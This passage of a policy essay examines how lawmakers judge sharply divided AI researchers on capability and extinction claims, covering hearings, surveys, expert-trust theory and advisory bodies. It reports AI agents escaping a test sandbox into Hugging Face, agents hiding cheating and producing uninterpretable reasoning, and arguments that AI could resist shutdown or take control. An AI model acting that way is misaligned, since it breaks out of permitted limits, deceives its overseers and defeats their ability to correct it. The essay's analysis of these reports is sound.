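# How Policymakers Weigh Sharply Divided Senior Researchers on AI Capability Claims

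## What the researchers disagree about and why it reaches policymakers

Governments that regulate artificial intelligence (AI) depend on researchers to tell them what the technology can do and where it is heading. Those researchers disagree, most sharply at the top of the field. Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science, for their work on the neural networks behind today's AI. Hinton and Bengio now warn governments about loss of control, in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system that acts against their wishes, but LeCun calls an AI takeover science fiction.

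A minister cannot resolve this by picking the more eminent side, because both sides include eminent researchers. Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *"We're racing towards huge dangers," AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says*. LeCun's side includes Michael I. Jordan, a pioneer of machine learning. Cerf (2026) notes in *Michael I. Jordan on AI* that the journal *Science* has described Jordan as the most influential computer scientist.

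The warnings became a political matter in May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, a US non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. According to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026), the signers included Hinton, Bengio and the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. These companies build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. In a YouGov poll that July, 70% of 1,001 US voters agreed with the statement. In September 2026 the researchers made their case to officials in person, with Hinton briefing US senators and Bengio addressing the UN Security Council a week later. The officials face an evidence dilemma, in which they must either act early on weak evidence or wait and risk acting too late.

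### Four questions that debate runs together

Senior researchers disagree about what AI systems can do now, what they will be able to do and by when, how dangerous that would be, and what governments should do about it.

Answers to the first two questions are capability claims, statements about what AI can do today or will be able to do by some date. Testing can in principle settle claims about the present, and forecasts can be checked when their dates arrive. Judging danger also requires a theory of how the systems would behave and how well people would contain them. The choice of policy depends on values and costs as well as facts, so two people who agree on every fact can still disagree about what to do.

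In July 2026, AI agents (programs that take actions on their own) broke out of an OpenAI test and into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Bengio and LeCun both accept that current agents can do this. 박 (2026), in *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"…개발 속도조절론에 반박*, reported from Seoul that LeCun also grants that AI does more than replay existing human knowledge in two fields, mathematics and software.

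LeCun and Bengio agree on little else. LeCun expects gradual progress across separate fields and rules out the sudden arrival of a superhuman system. Bengio told AFP that AI "might not even need human beings anymore" to act in the physical world, with the destruction of humanity as one extreme outcome, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). LeCun told Forlini (2026), in *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*, that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do" and that the sandboxes, the sealed environments meant to hold them, leaked. In *Professor Yoshua Bengio's speech at the UN Security Council*, Bengio described agents that acted against instructions and altered their answers to hide their cheating. LeCun wants competent engineering under proper safety standards and opposes slowing development,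 while Bengio wants governments to license frontier AI.

Part of the disagreement is factual, and anyone with the logs could check what instructions the agents had. But the two men disagree mostly about whether better sandboxes will still contain better agents, which a legislator could not learn from the logs.

### The positions in late 2026

Hinton's main argument is that a capable system given a goal will derive subgoals that nobody gave it, such as keeping itself running or taking control, because these help it finish the job. Ma (2026), in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end*, recounts Hinton's example of an AI given the task of reducing carbon dioxide. A moderately intelligent agent would conclude that the best way is to get rid of people. A really smart one would work out that people wanted less carbon dioxide to live better, so more intelligence might help, provided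 that the system's main concern is human well-being. Hinton says its main concern at present is whatever goal it has. He estimates a 10% to 20% risk of human extinction from AI within the next few decades. Constantin (2026), in *'We're creating alien beings'*, reports that Hinton told the *Guardian* this was not a specific prediction and compared it to a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, which nobody would board. Hinton wants independent evaluators to test models, as in drug regulation.

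Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, made a more formal version of the argument in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. A machine that pursues a fixed objective has a reason to prevent its own shutdown, since it cannot achieve the objective once it is off. People also reliably omit things they care about when they write objectives down. Russell proposes building machines that remain uncertain about what people want and therefore defer to them.

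Bengio relies less on theory and points to misbehaviour that independent experts have documented, and to companies that admit catastrophic risks yet offer no convincing technical solution. He argues that developers should have to demonstrate a system's safety to independent experts before training or deploying it, and that they should also have to report security incidents and carry liability insurance, as in aviation or nuclear energy.

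The sceptics make different arguments, so evidence against one argument can leave another unaffected. LeCun's argument is about architecture. He says that systems that learn from existing text do not understand the physical world well enough, and that progress needs a new kind of system that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings. He makes an exception for mathematics and software, but these make up much of AI research, and the most alarming forecasts start with the automation of that research. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* describes a worldview in which this automation sets off a surge in capabilities.

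Jordan objects to the idea of superintelligence itself. By his account, Hinton reasons that science has worked out how the brain learns, that engineers can reproduce this in silicon and copy it without limit, and that pooling what the copies learn produces exponential growth. "None of the steps in this argument is credible," Jordan told Cerf. He blames the Hugging Face break-in on bad engineering, of a kind he says chemical engineers would never have tolerated. This reply barely addresses Hinton's subgoal argument, since Jordan denies that such systems are coming and Hinton describes what they would do if they came.

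Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, can concede much more about AI capabilities than LeCun can. In their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology", they argue that a capability changes the world only as fast as organisations adopt it, a process that took decades for electricity. They expect people to keep control through ordinary means such as audits, monitoring and limits on what a system may access. They therefore want governments to build resilience against many possible harms rather than restrict who may develop the technology. A series of better models would count against LeCun's view but barely weaken theirs. Rapid adoption with the safeguards removed would seriously weaken their view.

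Some of the warnings come from company insiders. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe that it could kill us all" before the decade is out, a post that alarmed Congress. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, publicly confirmed the belief, and his colleague Samuel Marks wrote that extinction could come within a few years, as Solender (2026) reported in *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings*. Tom's Hardware's *More than 10% chance AI 'could kill all humans'* reported one Anthropic safety researcher's estimate for the next ten years. Paul Christiano, who wrote an influential 2016 safety paper with Anthropic's future chief executive Dario Amodei, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", according to Chivers (2026) in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's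 human extinction warning*. The insiders' authority comes from having seen the systems up close, but Coxon's statement is about what his colleagues believe, so it is good evidence that they believe it and weaker evidence that they are right.

### Interests on every side

Each camp accuses the other of having something to sell, and each has a point.

Kennedy (2026), in *'Godfather' of artificial intelligence warns an AI 'Chernobyl' is coming*, expresses some astonishment that Anthropic sold shares to the public in November 2026 while its chief executive warned of catastrophe. Jordan thinks the warnings give companies an excuse for missing their targets once they answer to shareholders. LeCun calls the same warnings the worst marketing campaign imaginable. Both criticise the companies, but they cannot both be right about how the warnings affect business. Hong (2026), in *'They must be doing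 it for ulterior reasons'*, reported that Jensen Huang, who puts the chance of an AI doomsday at 0%, suspects "ulterior reasons". Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips that frontier models run on, and a slowdown would reduce its sales.

LeCun was Meta's chief AI scientist and now chairs AMI Labs, a Paris company. According to Constantin (2026), in *'I think he's completely deluded'*, it builds "world models" for industry, the approach that LeCun says must replace today's. Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero to develop safe AI and in September 2026 secured CAN$300 million for it from the governments of Canada and Germany. Russell's research centre at Berkeley began with a grant from Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, the philanthropic movement that LeCun blames for much of the alarm. Jordan holds a chair in "markets and learning" at Inria, the French public research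 institute, and has argued since 2019 that economics is the right way to look at AI. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote the book *AI Snake Oil*, and much of their public reputation rests on being right about hype.

A legislator who discounted everyone with an interest would have nobody to listen to. Statements that go against the speaker's own interests deserve more weight, at least as evidence of sincerity. Hinton left Google in 2023 to speak freely, and Fortune reported that May that he had money in Cohere, an AI company whose chief executive called such fears "detached from the reality". Jordan says that employees who resign with a warning give up little because they already have their stock options. This seems to be wrong in Coxon's case, since Solender reports that he left after four months and gave up his equity. Coxon could still be mistaken, and LeCun can accept that the people he calls deluded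 mean what they say.

### What the rest of the field thinks

In the newest large survey, researchers at University College London asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries an open question, "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam sorted the answers by hand in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* Of 3,718 responses, 10.6% named malicious use, 9.9% misuse, 8.8% misinformation and 7.1% jobs. Existential risk was named in 3.4%, and the alignment and control of AI in another 4.0%.

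Karanam reads this as a corrective to talk of extinction. It is one as far as priorities go, but the researchers were asked only what worried them most, so the answers would have missed anyone for whom extinction came second. The researchers also answered before the incidents of summer 2026, which may have changed some of their minds.

An older survey, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), asked for probabilities. In October 2023 it polled 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. According to *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), 1,321 of them answered a question about the chance that AI causes "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 5%. For a version limited to the next hundred years, the mean was 14.4%.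 *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) sets that mean beside individual estimates ranging from practically zero to 99.9%. The mean is so far above the median because a minority gave very high estimates.

So the two surveys are compatible. Many researchers seem to see a small chance of disaster and spend their days worrying about something else.

Critics distrust the 2023 survey's numbers. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* tied the survey to effective altruism and relayed the complaint that speculation about extinction draws attention away from discrimination, privacy and labour rights. The wording of the questions is perhaps a more serious weakness. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would outperform people at every task, and others when machines could fully automate every occupation. The questions sound nearly alike, yet the forecasts gave a 50%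 chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. A later expert panel, LEAP, had a related problem. The Forecasting Research Institute announced that its experts gave "rapid" AI progress by 2030 a 23% chance, but it had actually asked them what share of the panel would later pick the rapid scenario as the closest match. The institute corrected its report after readers objected, according to a discussion under *Introducing LEAP*.

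### Aggregation, calibration and adversarial review

Aggregation is any rule that turns several experts' judgements into one, such as averaging, weighting or voting. The choice of rule can matter more than the choice of experts. Published estimates of the chance of catastrophe include 0% from Huang, 15% from Hinton (the middle of his range) and 99.9% from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their mean is 38.3% and their median is 15%. Their geometric mean, which multiplies the numbers before taking a root, is zero, because any 0% estimate makes the result zero. The three also mean slightly different things by catastrophe. An official who hears only "the experts' estimate" can't tell which rule produced it.

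Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur. A forecaster who gives 10% to each of twenty unrelated events should see about two of them happen. But if the true rate were 20%, two or fewer would still happen about one time in five, so twenty forecasts are weak evidence of calibration. Forecasts of extinction can't build a record. Hinton's estimate of a 10% to 20% risk over decades could not have been proved wrong by 2026, although Huang says that all of Hinton's predictions have been wrong. Shorter-term forecasts can be checked, and both camps have made some that were wrong. Hinton said in 2016 that deep learning would beat radiologists within five years, perhaps ten, and that hospitals should stop training them. LeCun said in 2022 that no model could learn from text alone that an object on a table moves when someone pushes the table, and chatbots soon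 answered such questions correctly. Epoch AI and two partner groups now compare a year's forecasts of AI progress with the outcomes, and forecasting tournaments do the same on a larger scale. No one knows whether skill at forecasting one year ahead carries over to forecasting twenty years ahead.

Adversarial review assigns a person or team to challenge a claim or assessment. Unlike a critic in the press, the reviewer has a duty to look for faults, ideally has access to the evidence, and can expect an answer. Jordan's remark about stock options would not have survived such a review. A reviewer would also have asked to see the instructions given to the agents that Bengio called disobedient and LeCun called obedient. In an adversarial collaboration, the opponents do the work jointly and agree in advance what evidence would change their minds. The method works best on claims that can be tested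 against evidence within a few years, so it suits claims about capabilities better than estimates of the odds of extinction.

### When a procedure has held up

Legislatures, regulators and advisory bodies have tried many procedures for handling a split like this one, some of which were first used in climate science, public health or finance. From here on, whether a procedure "held up" depends on five criteria.

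1. Accuracy where outcomes are known. What the procedure told decision-makers should match what then happened. For AI only short-range claims have outcomes so far, which is one reason to look at older fields.
2. Visible dissent. An outsider should be able to see who disagreed, and why. A report that boils Hinton and LeCun down to "some experts are concerned" fails here even though the phrase is true.
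3. Survival under scientific and legal challenge. Hostile experts will re-analyse the findings, and companies may sue over rules that rest on them. The findings should still stand afterwards.
4. Use by decision-makers. Somebody with authority must have acted on the result, by writing it into a law or changing a decision because of it. A polite reception does not count.
5. Speed. The answer has to arrive before the decision does. Hinton told reporters after the Senate briefing that Congress may have one year left to impose safety measures. If he is right, a three-year assessment is useless to it, however careful.

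The criteria conflict. Review by hostile experts takes months, which is too long in an emergency, and a committee that publishes every dissent gives its critics statements to quote against it. Accuracy comes first wherever anyone can measure it, because a procedure can be fast and popular with ministers and still be wrong.

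## Legislative hearings and how lawmakers choose whom to believe

When lawmakers want to hear from experts, they usually hold a hearing. Hearings cost little, take only weeks to arrange, and let the public watch. They also let one politician, the committee's chair, choose which experts testify.

### From the invitation to the printed record

In the US Congress, the committee chair chooses a hearing's subject, title and most of its witnesses, usually after staff have talked to the candidates and learned roughly what each would say. The minority party names the rest, often one witness on a panel of four. The rules of both chambers entitle the minority to call its own witnesses, but no rule requires a panel to be balanced by scientific opinion. A scientific dispute therefore tends to get a balanced panel only if it follows party lines, and the AI dispute doesn't. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator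 who wants AI regulation, is at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026).

A hearing's title often shows how the committee has framed the issue, and two titles from 2026 leave little room for a witness who rejects their premise. Hawley's subcommittee met on 30 September 2026 to discuss "Rogue AI: Securing the Homeland Against AI Agent Attacks". Two months later, the House Science Committee held *Innovation at Work* (2026), a hearing on how AI "is improving American lives and advancing discovery".

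Witnesses submit written testimony, normally at least a day before the hearing, and it can run to many pages with footnotes. For a hearing on AI security on 4 June 2026, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) received testimony about a suspected Chinese-linked group that had used AI agents against Asian technology firms. *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security* (Hendrix, 2026) lists among the witnesses a Google vice-president, the head of an association of frontier AI companies and the chief executive of a security start-up. These witnesses know a lot about attacks, but they also work for firms that build AI or sell protection, or for those firms' association.

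House rules require witnesses from outside government to disclose related federal grants and contracts, payments from foreign governments, and any post as an officer or adviser of an organisation with an interest in the hearing's subject. The disclosure form does not cover shares or philanthropic funding, the interests that the two camps in AI most often criticise each other for having.

The chair and the senior member of the minority open the hearing with statements. In a 2023 hearing on AI, which the House Homeland Security Committee later printed, the chair said that its purpose was "to receive testimony from a panel of expert witnesses". Most hearings receive testimony and decide nothing. Each witness speaks for about five minutes. *Senate Testimony Sept 2026* (Kokotajlo, 2026) reproduces the talk that Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI forecaster who now runs the non-profit AI Futures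 Project, gave to Hawley's subcommittee. He fitted in a forecast, three reasons why misbehaving AI systems will become harder to catch, and two policy proposals. He made the fuller case in a written version, which members did not have to read.

Members question the panel in turn, alternating between the parties, commonly for five minutes each. The five minutes include the answers, so a long technical reply uses up the time for a follow-up, and the next member may well change the subject. A member can also use the whole five minutes for a speech.

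The hearing record includes nearly everything Congress hears. Members can also add documents that nobody reads aloud. In Rev's *FEMA Disaster Response Hearing*, a transcript from another field, the chair enters two organisations' letters by unanimous consent within the first minute. After the hearing, members may send witnesses further written questions. The committee posts the video and the testimony, and an official printed transcript follows, sometimes many months later. But no member has to write down which witness was more convincing, or why, so the record may not show what Congress concluded.

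### Two panels in 2023

On 25 July 2023 a Senate Judiciary subcommittee heard from Yoshua Bengio, Stuart Russell and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, chaired it, and Hawley was the senior Republican. Amodei warned that within two or three years AI could enable many more people to carry out large-scale biological attacks. All three witnesses wanted government oversight of the most powerful systems, so a senator who heard only from them could reasonably have concluded that the field agreed.

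Yann LeCun testified before a different committee, the Senate Intelligence Committee, on 19 September. He appeared with two scholars of security and technology policy and argued for the open release of AI models. Blumenthal and Hawley had already published a framework on 8 September that would have required developers of advanced general-purpose models to hold a licence. LeCun's testimony came too late to have much effect on the framework, which never became law.

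Within eight weeks, the Senate heard from Bengio, who believed that systems that learn from text would become dangerous, and from LeCun, who believed they wouldn't. It never had them explain their reasons to each other.

The Senate once brought the two camps together, in December 2023, when Chuck Schumer, then majority leader, held a forum on "doomsday scenarios". Its guests included Andrew Ng, a prominent machine-learning researcher who considers the argument that AI could cause human extinction baseless, and Malo Bourgon of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has warned of that danger longer than almost anyone. Participants submitted written statements, but the discussion was closed to the press and public. Although senators may have learned a good deal from it, outsiders cannot check how well either side answered the other.

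### Three hearings in 2026

The first of the 2026 cases was a roundtable, where members and guests talk more freely than in a hearing. A House Oversight subcommittee held it on 16 April under the title "Artificial Intelligence and American Power", and the panel mixed AI executives, academics and people introducing AI at large companies. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), published by the office of Rep. Dave Min, names three panelists: Mark Beall, a former Pentagon official who works for an AI policy group; Spencer Overton, a law professor; and Robert Atkinson, who founded a technology think tank.

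Eli Crane, a Republican from Arizona, asked whether anyone on the panel felt that "we might be simultaneously engineering our own destruction". This is close to the question that divides the senior researchers. Atkinson replied, "I don't think it's going to kill us," but said the government should seriously fund safety research because people need to know much more about how the models work. His answer was sensible enough, but none of the three named panellists is an AI researcher. The sceptical view therefore came from someone who could not have defended it against Bengio on technical grounds, and Bengio was not there to question him. The subcommittee's senior Democrat, Maxwell Frost, told colleagues he did not trust Congress to put "common sense guardrails" in place. Five months later, Solender found federal lawmakers still at the "concepts of a plan" stage.

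Hawley's Senate hearing on 30 September had a much more expert panel. Liu (2026), in *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*, names five witnesses. Chris Painter leads METR, the evaluation group that had investigated the Hugging Face break-in, and Marius Hobbhahn leads Apollo Research, which tests models for deception. Kokotajlo is from the AI Futures Project, Paul Ohm teaches law at Georgetown, and Kurt Gaudette is an executive at Dragos, an industrial security firm. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, declined an invitation.

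No senior sceptic spoke at the hearing. Gaudette came closest to playing down AI's capabilities when he said that AI is not necessarily inventing new ways to attack industrial systems but "compressing time and lowering the barrier to entry". Kokotajlo told the senators that the agents in the break-in "knew that what they were doing was out of scope" and did it anyway, and no other witness gave a competing account of what the agents knew. LeCun says that the same agents did what they had been asked to do. If he had been on the panel, a senator could have asked him and Kokotajlo what instructions the agents had, and then asked Painter, whose organisation had looked into it.

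The same thing happened with a more startling claim. Ruben Gallego, a Democrat from Arizona, asked Hobbhahn how far AI systems were from communicating in a form that people could no longer clearly interpret. "Minus 12 months," Hobbhahn said. He explained that researchers studying one OpenAI model the year before had seen reasoning that was partly not in English and that people could not fully understand. This matters more if it is true of most of what such models do than if it affects only a few passages, and a hostile expert would have asked which was the case.

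Instead, the senators argued with one another about China. Joni Ernst said that China would not pause if America did. Gallego doubted that a government that restricts the internet so severely would let rogue agents "go crazy". This was a good point, and he didn't need to understand machine learning to make it.

Almost immediately, Hawley and the Democrat Chris Murphy introduced a bill that would make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, 2026, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*). Hawley argued at the hearing that "if you break it, you pay for it". That reasoning does not depend on who is right about superintelligence, so it might appeal as much to someone who blames the break-in on careless engineering as to someone who fears extinction. Perhaps this is why the one-sided panel did less damage than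 it might have.

New York City's council went further than Congress in making witnesses attend. *'These firms owe it to the public'* (Stan, 2026) reported that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta agreed to testify under oath on 5 October and that the council subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI. Speaker Julie Menin had never used the subpoena power before, according to *The City Council has subpoenaed Elon Musk's SpaceXAI* (Tissera, 2026). On the morning of the hearing, *NYC Council hearing to put AI risks in the spotlight* (Chen, 2026) reported that the company had responded but was unlikely to send anyone.

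Three former insiders also appeared. Jacob Coxon, who had left Anthropic a month earlier, volunteered. Gioino (2026) reports in *It's 'more likely than not' humanity loses control* that Kokotajlo and Alex Turner, who had left Google DeepMind in June over a Pentagon contract, testified under subpoena. A subpoena can help a willing witness who has signed a confidentiality agreement, because the law then compels the testimony, though neither man's reason for testifying under subpoena is on record here.

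Coxon told the council that people would more likely than not lose control of AI, and Turner put the chance of an AI takeover at "roughly one in three". Menin then asked the companies for their figures. Meta's Shane Cahill did not have a precise framework in front of him for quantifying the risk, which Menin called "troubling at best", according to BKReader's *AI Could 'End in Human Extinction'*. Her annoyance is understandable, but anyone can produce a percentage without special knowledge, and an honest expert might decline to give one. Lawmakers who reward numbers will favour confident witnesses on either side.

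None of the seven company representatives and former insiders whom Chen names is a senior sceptic. BetaNYC's *NYC Council hearing transcripts* counts 106 speakers over ten hours, presumably including council members, so a sceptic may have spoken later in the day. Menin called the hearing to weigh a package of AI bills she had already put forward, so the testimony came after the main choices about what to propose. The proposals that day included whistleblower rewards, a right for individuals to sue, and third-party validation of models.

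### What a layperson can go on

These legislators were in a position that the philosopher Alvin Goldman analysed in his 2001 paper "Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?", where a novice hears two experts contradict each other on a subject the novice cannot judge. Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can assess it and exoteric if anyone can. He identifies five sources of exoteric evidence that might justify trusting one expert over the other: the experts' arguments, agreement from other experts, credentials, interests, and track records.

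Coxon's resignation was a fairly clear case of lawmakers having to choose whom to believe. Few members of Congress had probably heard of him before his post of 8 September 2026, but within days dozens, mostly Democrats, had called for urgent action. Ted Lieu promoted a bill that would require a human-operated "kill switch" in AI systems, while Bernie Sanders and Greg Casar promised a bill to pause advanced AI and ban superintelligence. On 13 September the Democrats' House leader, Hakeem Jeffries, said lawmakers must "act urgently" (ABC News, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to 'act urgently' on AI*, 2026). The next day, Gold and Wu reported in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress* (2026) that the House speaker, Mike Johnson, preferred a "partnership" with the companies.

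#### Argument

A novice usually can't tell whether an expert's technical premises are true. Goldman thinks the novice can still watch a debate and notice which expert answers the other's objections and which keeps avoiding them. He calls this indirect justification and admits it is fallible, since a quick, fluent speaker may just be a good debater.

Congress had nothing to watch when Coxon made his first statement, a post on X that reported a belief and gave few grounds for it. Four weeks later, he testified in New York that AI now writes most of the code at these companies, "and people do not check it that carefully anymore". A council member can understand that claim and could ask the companies whether it is true. The step from unchecked code to extinction is much harder for a layperson to judge, and a critic's objections would have been most useful there.

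Drawing every witness from one camp is the most serious fault in how committees choose witnesses. Of Goldman's five sources of evidence, a hearing is best placed to supply an exchange between rivals, which a one-sided panel makes impossible.

#### Agreement

Hawley relied openly on numbers when he began an investigation of OpenAI with 16 questions and a demand for documents. Axios' *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face breach* (2026) quotes a letter in which he told Altman that "more AI experts are warning about the existential risks of AI", and that three Anthropic researchers had that week put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%.

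Goldman shows with some probability theory why counting heads can mislead. A piece of testimony changes the odds of a claim according to this rule:

new odds = old odds × (chance of the testimony if the claim is true ÷ chance of the testimony if it is false)

Suppose a senator starts at odds of 1 to 9 that the danger is real, a probability of 10%, and thinks an insider is twice as likely to warn of it if it is real as if it isn't. One warning moves the odds to 2 to 9, or about 18%. Three independent warnings multiply the odds by eight, to 8 to 9, or about 47%. But if the second and third insiders would repeat the first one's opinion whether or not it was true, their warnings don't change the odds, and the senator should stay at 18%. Goldman gives the example of a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes, so that even a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his word.

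Colleagues at one company are only partly independent witnesses. Anthropic attracts people who already worry about AI, and they have presumably heard each other's arguments many times. But each could see different parts of the work, and current employees had some reason to keep quiet because a share sale was approaching. The three researchers should therefore count as more than one independent witness but far fewer than three. In his letter, Hawley gives all three full weight and omits the experts who disagree.

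#### Credentials

Degrees, prizes and posts are useful because they show what other experts think of someone, but they don't help lawmakers choose between Bengio and LeCun. Coxon had a different kind of credential, having worked at OpenAI and, though for only four months, at Anthropic.

Members and reporters mostly treated the job as the qualification. This is right for some claims, because an employee may know what an unreleased model did last week, and no outside professor does, however eminent. But a forecast of extinction within the decade requires much more, including a view of how governments and companies will react, and four months at a laboratory give someone little authority on that. Goldman writes as if expertise covered a whole subject, but on AI, legislators would do better to ask who is in a position to know about each claim.

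#### Interests

An expert who gains from being believed deserves some skepticism. Coxon had given up his equity, so it is hard to attribute a commercial motive to him. The companies were easier to suspect. In October 2025 David Sacks, then President Trump's adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", meaning that it was using fear to obtain rules that would burden its smaller rivals. In September 2026 Trump called fears about AI a "hoax", according to BKReader.

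When the chief executives endorsed regulation after Coxon's post, Democrats in Congress warned that the Senate Commerce Committee's negotiations, which OpenAI supported most strongly, might let the industry police itself. Gold and Wu report that safety groups and Anthropic itself shared this worry. Both the White House and the Democrats thought that a company was asking for regulation out of self-interest, but they drew opposite conclusions about how much regulation there should be. Legislators can use a company's motive to judge whether to trust it, but they can learn very little about the danger that way.

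Goldman's list also leaves out the interests of the listener. *Democrats' AI Dilemma* (Mesa, 2026) cites a Washington Sun report on Caucus Pulse, an AI program that one of Jeffries' staff built to follow colleagues' posts. After Coxon resigned, the program recommended "hearings/oversight" on AI "rather than a bill". It also suggested that Jeffries avoid echoing Coxon's concerns because of the company's donations to Democrats. Jeffries' office said that he did not know about the program and never used its material. Still, human staff give this kind of advice every day, and it bears on whom a politician can believe without political risk.

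#### Track record

Goldman puts most hope in experts' past performance, because laypeople can eventually check some claims that only experts could assess when they were made. Only an astronomer can work out that an eclipse will be visible from a town on a given date, but anyone there that day can see whether it happens. A novice who has seen several such predictions come true has good reason to trust the next one.

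Unlike Coxon, Kokotajlo had a public record of forecasts to examine. In 2021 he published a year-by-year sketch of AI up to 2026, and many readers have since found its early years strikingly accurate. He also told Hawley's subcommittee there was about a 50% chance that companies would automate the whole AI research process by the end of 2028, a forecast members can check later. Members could take about a minute per witness to ask for one old prediction that came true, one that failed, and a new one with a date.

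One Democrat, the senior minority member on a committee, used the extremity of Coxon's predictions as a shortcut for judging his credibility. Speaking anonymously to Solender, the lawmaker said, "I think he's wrong", and added that anyone who arrives with "extreme predictions like that usually undermines their credibility".

This is partly reasonable, since every prediction of the end of the world so far has been wrong, and a person who announces something very improbable gives you some reason to doubt their judgement. But the rule depends only on the conclusion, so anyone applying it would dismiss a correct warning of catastrophe along with the false ones, whatever the evidence about the speaker. Goldman's five sources are useful because a novice can examine them without first deciding who is right. The ranking member had already decided, and perhaps some of those who believed Coxon had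 too, since Lieu was already pushing his bill.

### A committee that wrote down its reasons

British select committees also choose their witnesses and hear them in public. But a committee of the House of Lords, Parliament's unelected chamber, normally ends an inquiry with a report that states conclusions and cites the evidence for them in numbered paragraphs, and the government must reply to it.

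The Lords Communications and Digital Committee published "Large language models and generative AI" on 2 February 2024, after hearing 41 witnesses and reading more than 900 pages of written evidence. The committee divided the subject of catastrophic risk into three parts, which no US hearing had done: near-term security threats, such as easier cyberattacks; catastrophes on the scale of thousands of deaths in the UK or damage in the tens of billions; and threats to human existence. For each, it considered how the harm might come about and gave a judgement with a date.

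The committee concluded that a catastrophe was not likely within three years, but that it could not rule one out as the next generation of models arrived and open models spread. It thought existential risks were "almost certain" not to materialise within three years and "highly likely" not to within ten. On the scale that British intelligence analysts use, "almost certain" means at least 95% and "highly likely" means roughly 80% to 90%. Read that way, the committee left a 10% to 20% chance that existential risks would materialise within a decade, so it hardly dismissed them, although many people thought it had. The peers probably did not intend their words to be read so precisely.

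They also said nobody had good warning indicators for a rapid increase in capabilities, and asked the UK's AI Safety Institute to work on some. They thought the government had paid too much attention to remote dangers and too little to immediate risks and opportunities. They treated witnesses' interests as a problem for institutions to manage, and recommended safeguards against regulatory capture.

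All of this is specific enough that readers can tell exactly what they disagree with. By early December 2026, with two months of the three-year period left, no catastrophe on the stated scale had happened. This supports the report only slightly, since nearly everybody would have made the same forecast. The ten-year judgement looks more open to doubt because it was made before AI agents were breaking into other companies' systems and could not take that evidence into account.

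Written reasons don't correct a biased choice of witnesses either. If the committee had heard only LeCun's side, it could have written an equally tidy report with worse conclusions. But readers could have seen from the footnotes whose evidence was missing, and the members would have had to explain why.

### Advisers on the staff

Congress once had its own office for studying technical questions, the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA). It created OTA in 1972 and put it under a board of six senators and six representatives, split evenly between the parties. When a committee asked for a study, the staff assembled an advisory panel that deliberately included people who disagreed, took their comments, sent drafts to outside reviewers, and published a report under OTA's name. The panel did not have to endorse the report, so a determined opponent among its members could not block it. OTA usually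 set out several policies with their advantages and disadvantages, and left the choice to Congress.

The most instructive case from the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) was a dispute over a capability claim. In 1983 President Reagan proposed to shield the United States from nuclear missiles, partly with weapons in space. Physicists disagreed bitterly about whether this could work, and no such shield has ever been built. In 1984 OTA published a paper by Ashton Carter, a physicist who later became secretary of defence. Carter had access to classified information, and judged the prospect of a perfect or near-perfect defence "so remote" that it should not be the basis of public expectations or national policy. The Pentagon demanded that OTA withdraw the paper. OTA asked outside experts to review it, and did not withdraw it after they supported it.

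A hearing could not have done this, because Carter had months, the security clearance to read what the enthusiasts were reading, and an employer that would be embarrassed by mistakes in either direction. An equivalent for AI would need staff able to examine the logs of the Hugging Face agents instead of asking witnesses what the agents were doing.

OTA had weaknesses too. Its full studies often took a year or two, which is a long time in AI. Some Republicans thought it leaned to the left, and the missile-defence paper had added to that impression. Its even-handed board kept it going for two decades, but the new Republican majority wanted savings and cut its funding. OTA closed in September 1995, having produced about 750 studies on a budget of some $20 million a year.

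Other bodies took over parts of the Office of Technology Assessment's (OTA's) work. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending, began doing technology assessments in 2002 and enlarged the team responsible for them in 2019. Its assessments, much like OTA's, present options without recommending one. The Congressional Research Service answers members' questions, often in confidence, and summarises debates without taking sides. The Committee on House Administration's June 2026 hearing, *The Congressional Research Service and the Future of AI-Enabled Policy Analysis* (2026), was about using AI in this kind of work. Unlike OTA, neither body combines a bipartisan board of members of Congress with a staff that works only on technology assessment.

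Offices also borrow experts through fellowships, which makes the adviser's own interests relevant. Politico reported in October 2023 that the Horizon Institute for Public Service, with money from Open Philanthropy, was paying AI fellows in congressional offices. Critics objected that a funder worried about extinction was supplying the people who explained AI to Congress. The fellows may have given good advice, but a member with no other technical staff would have had trouble judging it.

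### The select committee that Congress has not yet formed

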